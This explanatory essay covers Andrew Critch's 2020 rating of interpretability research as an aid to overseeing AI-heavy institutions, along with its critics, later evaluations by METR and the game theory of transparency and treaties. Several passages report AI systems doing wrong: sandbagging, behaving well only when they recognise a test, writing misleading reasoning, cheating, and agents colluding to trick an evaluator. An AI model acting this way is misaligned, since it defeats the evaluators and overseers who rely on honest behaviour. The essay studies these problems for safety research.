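# Andrew Critch's 2020 assessment of interpretability as an aid to overseeing AI-heavy institutions

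## What Critch rated and how interpretability scored

Interpretability research tries to make the reasoning and decisions of AI systems understandable to humans. It is needed because of how engineers build modern AI. They train a neural network by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that engineers decide how the network learns but not what it learns. A bank or a ministry can come to depend on a system whose workings nobody on its staff can describe.

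On 19 November 2020, Andrew Critch, a mathematician then working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. He rated ten areas of AI research by how much further work in them might help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad. Interpretability scored 8 out of 10, tied with accountability for the highest rating.

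Critch wrote for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields, so he rated areas in which groups were already publishing results and mostly left aside directions that existed only as proposals. He formed his views over two years of work on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report he wrote with David Krueger.

### Existential safety and alignment

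Critch uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity at least as severe as extinction. "AI safety" is much broader and also covers problems such as self-driving car crashes. He uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Some people use the word to mean making AI good for humanity in general, but Critch does not, partly because he thinks "AI governance" already names that broader problem.

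Critch does not believe that alignment ensures existential safety. Alignment research mostly deals with one person and one AI system, while he expects the hardest existential risks to arise from interactions among many people and AI systems. Progress in alignment also lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties about their use.

This worry was about half of Critch's motivation for writing the post, and his scores reflect it. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want and so is close to the core of alignment.

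### The scales and the scores

Critch scored every area on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. For helpfulness, he asked what products and services further contributions to an area would probably produce, and whether those would make existential safety more likely. He did not assume that only well-meaning people would use the results. Preference learning scored badly because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements.

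Educational value measures how much a researcher who already cares about existential safety would gain by studying the area, regardless of the area's effect on the world. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks necessary, so a popular field can still score high. He scored each area's neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast its score for 2030.

| Area | What researchers in it work on | Simplest setting (humans/AI systems) | Helpfulness |
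|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making AI reasoning understandable to humans | Single/single | 8/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions answerable for the effects of AI | Multi/multi | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7/10 |
| Fairness | Constraining AI decisions to meet definitions of fairness | Multi/single | 6/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | Designing how people and machines work together | Single/single | 6/10 |
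| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping AI systems from doing unintended damage during a task | Single/single | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of agents and their decisions | Zero/single | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | Zero/multi | 2/10 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | Zero/single | 1/10 |
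| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | Single/single | 1/10 |

Critch rated interpretability 8/10 for helpfulness and 6/10 for educational value. He rated its neglect 8/10 in 2015 and 6/10 in 2020, and projected 2/10 for 2030 because he expected companies to take up the work for their own reasons. He based the educational score on the fact that some researchers had surprised people by keeping their models interpretable without giving up much performance. Critch thought this should raise expectations of how much openness society can ask of institutions that run on AI.

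Critch calls the scores, including the 8, "entirely subjective". He wrote with almost no deference to other researchers' judgement and warned that this would make his opinions more erratic. He also did not tie points on the scale to amounts of risk, so the scores provide little more than a ranking.

Each score is a net figure, so the table does not separate areas that do little from areas that do both good and harm, as a commenter named Raemon pointed out in a later review. Agent foundations is the clearest case. Its 3/10 combines work that Critch thought could be extremely helpful if well aimed with uses he feared, such as companies learning to steer public opinion. Interpretability's 8 is high because he saw little harm to weigh against the benefits in 2020. He called going into the field "a pretty robustly safe and valuable career move".

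The third column of the table uses the scheme that organises *ARCHES*. The first word gives the number of human stakeholders in a setting and the second gives the number of AI systems, so multi/single means many people and one system. Critch thought the problems tend to become more important and more neglected as these numbers rise.

Interpretability's top score can fit that view despite its single/single label, because the label records only the simplest setting in which an area is useful. Interpretability is already useful to one developer examining one model, but its main value can still lie between institutions. Similarly, the accounts a shopkeeper keeps to run her own shop also let a bank lend to her.

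### What counts as interpretable

Critch distinguishes between "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable", which many authors treat as synonyms. A system is transparent if users or developers can easily observe and track the important parts of its internal state. It is explainable if someone can produce useful explanations of its reasoning afterwards. It is interpretable if its reasoning has a structure that yields accurate, readable explanations without further engineering.

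He credits this last, strict notion to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can read this rule, apply it by hand and dispute it. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors.

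No expert wrote those rules down. An algorithm found them by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, another rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Brevity is part of what the algorithm optimises, and in that sense the model is readable by construction.

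If a deep neural network did the same job, its owner could print out every number inside it and still not understand how it reached its answers. The usual remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and offer that as the explanation. Rudin objects that if the copy were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the copy must be wrong somewhere. Even a copy that gives the same answers may use different information to reach them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

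Her case is strongest for tabular records such as these, where each column already means something to a person. It doesn't show that three rules could replace a chatbot.

Four of the seven papers that Critch lists as examples of valuable interpretability work are by Rudin and colleagues. Another is by Chris Olah and colleagues, and Olah's line of research led to mechanistic interpretability, which works out what the internal parts of trained neural networks compute. Researchers now apply it widely to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model studied in this way still fails Critch's strict definition, because every step of interpreting it takes additional engineering.

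A single unit inside the model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's internal activity as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then have to describe what each feature represents, and now often use another language model to do this. They also have to alter features and check how the output changes, because a description can sound right even if the model doesn't use the feature.

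The autoencoder may also be inaccurate, reproducing the model's activity by a different route from the model's own. Barez and colleagues judge that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Surveys classify these tools differently. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups them with after-the-fact explanation because they approximate the model's computation, while *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives them their own category. Both separate them from models that are interpretable by design. In Critch's terms, today's large language models are partly explainable.

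Some developers are building interpretability into the model itself. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts with human-readable labels, so a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to any output. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used two to sixteen times as much computing power. In the team's smaller experiments, the performance penalty from the concept layer stayed fixed as models grew.

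Steerling-8B is the closest a language model has come to Rudin's ideal. It still falls short because part of each prediction bypasses the labelled concepts, and the exact breakdown covers only the last step, after an ordinary network has done most of the computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey from earlier in the year, found that designs of this kind typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Steerling-8B narrows that gap at a modest size, but it doesn't show whether the same is possible for the much larger models that companies and governments most want to use.

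Critch's 8/10 still covers mechanistic work. He gave the score to a field of research, which he describes broadly enough to include Olah's work, and reserved the strict definition for systems. The distinction matters more when someone outside a company has to rely on an explanation, because they have to take each added step on trust.

### Three reasons, and the idea of a governance demand

Critch gives three reasons for the score. Progress in interpretability will make developers less likely to misjudge the systems they build. It will also make it easier to hold systems and their designers accountable for the principles those systems embody, perhaps before those principles do serious damage. And it could help competing institutions and nations cooperate and make treaties on operations that rely heavily on AI.

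He was least sure of the third reason. He writes that progress "will" do the first two but attaches "potentially" to the third, which he says "may turn out to be" the most important application.

All three rest on a view about how technical research changes what governments and companies do. Critch uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction." Companies also face pressure from consumers, but a company that meets a governance demand does more than please customers, because it proves that the demand can be met, perhaps after competitors have said it can't.

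Researchers can supply that proof early by anticipating a demand that will arise in the next 10 to 30 years and starting to publish solutions. Critch says this legitimises the demand, meaning that everyone can more easily see that it could become a legal or professional standard. When the pressure comes, methods for meeting the demand exist. If they were still ten years of research away instead of one, companies could much more easily claim that the public was asking for the impossible. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since that would spoil the credibility on which the process depends.

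Rudin's rule list is a small example of this mechanism. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her list makes the proposal credible because its three rules perform as well as COMPAS, so a vendor has to explain why the court should buy a secret model instead. Critch regarded interpretability as an answer to a demand that already existed in 2020, and he thought work of this kind was the most important contribution a computer scientist could make to existential safety.

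Koen Holtman, a reader of the post who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, objected that governments could already regulate AI companies the way they regulate such firms, without any advance in interpretability. Medical equipment makers must document how they develop and test a product, and a regulator can audit those records and keep the product off the market. Holtman is right about demands on how a company works, but records help less with demands about what a system has learned, because the developers who write them may not know.

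Daniel Filan objected that Critch wrote as if governance demands were good by default. Filan argued that many are unjust or useless, giving the example of established firms that capture their regulator and get rules that keep newcomers out. A method that makes demands feasible to meet will work as well for bad demands as for good ones. Critch disputed parts of Filan's analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should work only on demands that deserve to be met.

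## Helping developers judge their systems and outsiders hold them to account

Developers mostly judge a neural network by testing it and inferring from the outputs how it will behave in conditions they did not test. That inference can fail even when every test result is accurate, because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons and then give different answers when conditions change. Suppose a hospital's model learns to recognise pneumonia partly from a mark that one X-ray machine leaves on its images, and the hospital uses that machine for its sickest patients. The model scores well on the hospital's records but fails at another hospital. A developer who could see that the model relied on the mark would catch the fault before release.

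Critch's first reason for valuing interpretability is the modest claim that progress in it will reduce how far developers misjudge their systems. This lowers existential risk only if a tool reveals something true and important that testing missed, and the developer then repairs the model or holds it back.

### What reading a model adds to testing it

When a test result has two possible explanations, examining the model's internals can help evaluators tell which is right. For example, a new model's low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, because a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed would get the same score as one that lacked the ability.

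METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, faced this problem when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluators used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. The review helped them conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating.

Evaluators can read this text without mechanistic interpretability tools, but it may not match the computation that produces the answer. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to write harmless-sounding reasoning. METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that its results were not misleading. This meant that its assessment depended partly on trusting the developer. Better tools for reading the network's internal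 activity would let an evaluator check the text against the computation.

Some people expect far more from interpretability tools. They argue that a deceptive AI can tell its evaluators whatever they want to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder, so interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Some researchers who once accepted this argument now reject it. They think its supporters recognise the flaws of behavioural testing but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. Even the best tools for separating a network's overlapping concepts make errors, and a tool that finds no sign of deception may have failed to capture the part that contains it.

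These critics also doubt that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. They expect that, without a major breakthrough, neither behavioural tests nor interpretability will be highly reliable for AI systems far more intelligent than people. They use "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

They still want developers to use interpretability, because two imperfect checks can catch more than either does alone. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal check each miss one deceptive model in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same models. An internal check is therefore most useful when it can catch deceptive models that a behavioural test misses.

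In one such case, models now often suspect that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, so good results show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them all. Evaluators can edit the model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that the situation is real. If they could reliably read its internal activity, they could also check whether it treats the situation as a test without saying so.

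Critch's first reason is sound as the comparative claim he made, since developers with some insight into a model should make fewer mistakes than developers with none. It is weakest for the mistake that matters most to existential safety, trusting a capable system that deceives its developers, because such a system has an incentive to hide whatever interpretability tools look for.

Developers can also misjudge a system for reasons unrelated to its internals. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued a risk report with a section on AI's role in AI research and development. In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about model use, but METR thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the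 framing and the granularity of the questions. No tool for reading Claude's internals could have fixed these problems with the survey.

### Companies as black boxes

Critch's second reason is that interpretability helps outsiders hold a company to account. They usually do this after something has gone wrong, by establishing the harm, tracing its cause and deciding who is responsible. An opaque model makes the cause harder to trace, because investigators can see what the model did but not the principle behind it.

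A readable model also lets outsiders object before it causes harm. Anyone who reads Rudin's short rule list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, and a legislator can challenge that rule before a court detains anyone because of it. Critch hopes that people could challenge principles that threaten a whole society in the same way, since an inquiry after an extinction would come too late.

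In his discussion of accountability, the other area he scored 8/10, Critch describes technology companies as black boxes to society, much as their models are black boxes to the companies, because a company can develop almost anything it likes in a private laboratory. In 2020, he wrote that no public regulation specified how a company should handle a misaligned superintelligence, a fake news generator or a powerful tool for predicting and controlling human behaviour, and that virtually none prohibited building one.

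Critch contrasted this with the treatment of drug companies. Most companies are not allowed to knowingly develop synthetic viruses. A company that wants to must first be certified by showing that it can handle them safely, then follow standard protocols and submit to third-party audits. It would not be allowed to make up its own safety rules just because it promised not to release the virus. Critch thought that society should eventually stop accepting such promises from AI companies, some of which were trying to build systems that would be far more potent than most viruses if they got out.

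The comparison leaves out that an inspector of an AI laboratory has much less knowledge to draw on than an inspector of a virus laboratory, who can use an established science of how pathogens spread and which precautions contain them. Nobody can yet say in general which internal properties make a model dangerous, and interpretability could supply some of that knowledge. Critch wrote that accountability depends on transparency and explainability for judging the principles behind a harm, but also involves more than they can provide.

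Critch also raised the optimistic possibility that researchers who are uneasy about opaque products might become uneasy about opaque companies, and that their work on defining accountability for models might help regulators define it for firms. The opposite could also happen, since a company that explains its released models well may look open even when nobody outside knows what it is building.

Critch wanted accountability to cover the use of computing power as well as data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, limits what companies may do with people's data. Rules about data would not have applied to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without data from human games.

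### Whether accountability needs interpretability

Holtman objected that governments could regulate AI companies the way they regulate makers of medical equipment. He therefore ranked research on interpretability, fairness and accountability below areas with no low-tech substitute, such as corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Critch's example of the drug companies supports Holtman's objection, because every safeguard in it works without interpretability.

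An audit of a company's records, though, can establish only that the company ran its tests properly. If the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them, complete and accurate records may still be misleading. Medical regulators rarely face this problem, because a device such as an insulin pump doesn't work differently during an inspection.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised another difficulty in the comments on Critch's post. He expected most governance demands to take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a loose term such as fairness. Developers can work out which behaviours satisfy P, train the system to produce them, and use robustness research to make sure it keeps doing so in new situations. None of this requires reading the system's internals. Shah expected that within a decade this approach would ensure, for example, that language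 systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. His method draws on robustness research and on work close to preference learning, and Critch had scored both areas 1/10.

How widely Shah's method applies depends on whether people can recognise a violation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also commented, wondered whether Critch thought it harder to test for P than to make P last. He noted that many people instead expect much of the harm to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad during training. If those people are right, Shah's method can meet a large share of demands.

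Testing outputs works less well for demands about a system's reasons. A court may want a risk score that ignores race, and the dispute over COMPAS shows that outputs alone may not settle whether a score uses race or something correlated with it. A demand that a system behave well whether or not anyone is watching is even harder to check, since a system can appear to satisfy it in every test. Critch's second reason is about the principles that systems embody, and outsiders need some view of a system's internals to judge those principles.

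Filan's doubts about governance demands extend to accountability. Besides rules that protect established firms, he worried about rules written by people who know little about an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. He suggested that most people would say this of either the abortion laws in many conservative American states or the gun laws in many liberal ones. He also disputed Critch's view that GDPR had given humanity, at least in Europe, a bargaining position with technology companies. Filan pointed out that a company's board already serves some interests of some people and that EU regulation brings in other interests of other people, so whether the regulation is an improvement depends on the details.

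Critch replied that he valued GDPR because with it governments had begun to weigh in on what companies may design their systems to reason about, especially when the reasoning concerns people. Later rules could stop systems from using personal data to deceive or manipulate. This does not fully answer Filan's worry, since bad rules could build on the same precedent.

Filan, however, saw less reason to worry where extinction is at stake, because the wish for humanity to survive is widely shared and outsiders may be less biased than a company's own people about how dangerous its technology is. He thought that letting almost any wider group make demands of AI companies would likely be better for existential safety than leaving control to boards and employees.

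### What AI companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then check the same thing, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

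Unlike Critch's drug companies, the signatories have accepted audits without certification. The accord does not give outsiders the power to stop a company from building a model.

None of the four layers requires a company to explain how its models reach decisions. This supports Holtman, since the companies made their commitments without waiting for advances in interpretability. Yet the auditor must judge whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and those controls cover alignment. Records can show that a company looks for misaligned behaviour, but not that it would catch a model that behaves well only when observed. Without better ways of interpreting models, auditors may be unable to make the judgement the signatories have asked of them.

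Anthropic has since given outsiders unusually deep access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in certain narrow categories, including details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

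Anthropic says these limits exist because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

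### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR then carried out an eleven-week investigation at the company and set out its findings in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

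METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The critics who doubted interpretability made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, because they felt unable to predict what those systems might discover. That exception matters more now that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. But METR's estimate may hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and descriptions of what a network is doing are much harder to grade.

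METR was also able to compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. It concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Critch wanted outsiders to be able to challenge a company before any disaster, and METR did so using documents, data and interviews.

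The public can't check most of the evidence for the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. Even the people who saw everything remained unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

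Outsiders need both access to a company and a way to understand its models, and progress on one does not provide the other. Better interpretability would not have prevented the redactions. Even with excellent tools for reading Claude, an evaluator might have had to leave details out of a public report if Anthropic judged that they would help a competitor. Full publication would not have revealed how Claude reaches its decisions.

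## Transparency between institutions as a basis for cooperation

METR could examine Anthropic because the company invited it in. Rival companies and states start from distrust, and Critch's third reason is that interpretability could help such competitors cooperate and make treaties.

Critch raised the possibility that institutions which hand much of their work to AI will become "opaque to one another". Suppose two states promise not to sabotage each other's power grids. While people do the planning, each state can look for signs of an attack in orders and budgets, or hear of one from informants. Once an AI system does the planning, a readiness to attack may not appear in any document, and even officials who want to prove their good faith have no evidence to show. Each state then has to plan for the worst, and both lose an agreement they would have preferred. Critch expected some mutual transparency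 to make such agreements easier to reach and the AI systems easier to govern.

Critch cited three works of game theory for the link between transparency and cooperation. They show that players who can partly see one another's plans may cooperate where standard theory predicts they won't. All three come from agent foundations, the area he had scored 3/10, and none is about neural networks.

### When being seen makes cooperation pay

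Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, study several games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. If b is 3 and c is 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting leaves a player 1 better off whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both defect.

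That prediction assumes that changing your plan has no effect on what the other player does. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass dropped this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018), another of the works Critch cited. A translucent player thinks the other player may detect a change of plan, as a poker player's face may give away a bluff.

Take a player who intends to cooperate and expects the other to do so with probability β. The player also believes that a switch to defection would be noticed with probability α, and that the other would then defect too. The expected payoffs are:

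- from cooperating, βb − c
- from defecting, (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when αβb ≥ c, where α is the chance that defection is noticed. If β is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting unnoticed is worth 2.4, so α must be at least about 0.42.

This threshold depends on both trust and stakes. If β falls to 0.5, α must be at least 0.67, and if β is below a third, even certain detection isn't enough. Raising the benefit to 10 while β stays at 0.8 lowers the threshold to 0.125. An agreement that is very valuable to both sides can therefore hold even when inspection is poor, provided each side already expects the other to comply.

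α and β are beliefs, so they can be wrong. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate with unseen strangers in laboratory games because they bring expectations from everyday life into a setting where those expectations are arguably inappropriate. Similarly, a treaty that depended on an exaggerated belief in inspection could work for years and then collapse when one side learned how little the inspectors saw.

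Capraro and Halpern also prove that mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be stable among translucent players, so transparency makes cooperation possible but is not enough to bring it about.

### Programs that read each other

Critch published his own contribution in a logic journal in 2019, after an earlier version, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). The players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself. That rule is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

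Critch studied a more robust program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both programs cooperate if the length limit is large enough. This result is much harder to see, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Critch wrote that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got the answer wrong at first, as did he.

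The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if you can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the statement does have a proof. You can't prove that first condition for most statements, but for two FairBots it follows from their code, because they will find any short enough proof that they cooperate, and then cooperate. By the theorem such a proof exists, so they find it. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch proved a version with a limit, which covers programs that must eventually stop searching and act.

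In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use programs like these as simplified models of institutions. They compare FairBot's policy, "defect unless proof of cooperation", with the more trusting "cooperate unless proof of defection". Although the trusting policy never takes advantage of a cooperator, two institutions that follow it defect against each other when the limits on proof length are large enough. Löb's theorem applies to defection too, making the prediction of it self-fulfilling.

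The result matters for institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. If they become transparent while still prepared to defect on bad news, the transparency itself may end the cooperation. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first consider adopting a policy of cooperating once it knows the other side will. Two institutions that had done this and inspected each other could sign what the paper calls a "cooperative affidavit", a statement that both will cooperate. The affidavit would contain no means of enforcement, but the two sides' policies would make it true once both had read it.

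A pair with one suspicious program and one trusting program does worse. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the suspicious program would defect while the trusting one cooperated. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and checked the proof by computer. An institution that becomes transparent while still trusting others by default may lose out.

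FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent's code is too complicated for FairBot to find a proof, FairBot won't cooperate, even if the opponent was written to do so. Large neural networks are among the hardest programs to analyze, and nobody can prove that one will keep an agreement. Even for simple programs, trying every possible proof takes far too long, though Critch and colleagues expect better search methods to help.

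Language models can play a looser version of this game by reading code and predicting what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could predict if a strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of 239 strategies, and almost as often after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. They then had agents built on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and rewrite them over ten rounds. Before each rewrite, an agent could study its opponent's previous program.

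Full access to each other's code did not guarantee that agents cooperated. The researchers told some agents to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive when it benefited them, and some only to maximise their score. They then calculated which types would spread if successful types became more common. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the pure score-maximisers took over. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as agents came to rely on how the opponent had behaved.

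These agents made commitments through short, readable programs, while the network that wrote the programs stayed opaque. Institutions could do the same for some promises by routing sensitive decisions through simple code that the other side can inspect. This approach would be closer to Rudin's idea of interpretability than to the study of a network's internals, and it would work only if the network could not bypass the code.

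### Partial transparency and its dangers

No inspector will have as complete a view of another state's AI systems as FairBot has of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs with only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect.

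Whenever a model can recognise a behavioural test, its owner can make it behave differently everywhere else. Interpretability would add most to a treaty by exposing changes that don't affect test results, but a tool that a state could fool just as easily would add nothing.

Partial transparency can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs and the same payoffs as in the example above, varying how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 or less was enough, depending on the kind of signal.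 When they required certainty, only full transparency worked.

The exact numbers mean little outside these simulations, and the single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. But the results suggest that interpretability may never be good enough for states that insist on certainty, though states that accept some risk could use imperfect tools.

Duclaux and colleagues studied cooperation because they worry that AI systems will collude against the people overseeing them, for example when one model has the job of reporting another's misconduct. They point to the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Such collusion may become easier if models can read each other well, so it matters whether interpretability tools inform human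 inspectors or the models themselves.

Human institutions can collude too. In one of the games that Capraro and Halpern analyse, firms compete on price, and "cooperation" means that every firm charges the maximum, at customers' expense. Critch's third reason holds only if transparency helps agreements that protect outsiders more than it helps agreements that harm them, and the theory does not guarantee this.

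### What a treaty would have to verify

Suppose two states agree not to deploy a powerful AI model with certain dangerous properties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such an agreement into four tasks, and interpretability is mainly relevant to one of them.

| What inspectors must establish | Possible evidence | What interpretability could add |
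|---|---|---|
| No large data centres are hidden | Intelligence work, whistleblowers | Nothing directly |
| Known data centres do only the work their owners declare | Records from chips, network taps, power readings | Nothing directly |
| Declared models and outputs were produced as claimed | Repeating parts of the computation | Little |
| Declared models have the required properties | Tests and examination of the models | Evidence about aims and hidden behaviour |

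A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a forbidden aim in a declared model 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the α in Capraro and Halpern's formula is 0.3. That is below the 0.42 needed in the example, and better interpretability would not raise α.

Many possible rules, such as limits on computing power or the size of training runs, apply to machines and their use and don't require anyone to understand a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verifying the location of computing power, the absence of large training runs and the authenticity of model evaluations as separate problems. Governments could make progress on the first two even if models remained as opaque as they are now.

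A rule about a model's aims depends on inspectors knowing that the model they examine is the one in use, because a state could show them a harmless model and run another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world that would record traffic in a way both sides could trust. The records would give inspectors raw evidence of what the computers did, which they could use to check a state's claims about its models.

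Interpretability would matter most for promises about how a model will behave in situations that inspectors can't stage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use powerful AI against them. One option is to write respect for their sovereignty into the specification that American models are trained to follow. But training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, so a foreign government would also want to know what the model had learned. Countries still lack the technical means to show each other that their systems have a given property.

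Arms control offers a partial precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this case and notes that experts could check such measurements against objective standards. Interpretability has no equivalent that AI researchers would generally accept as conclusive.

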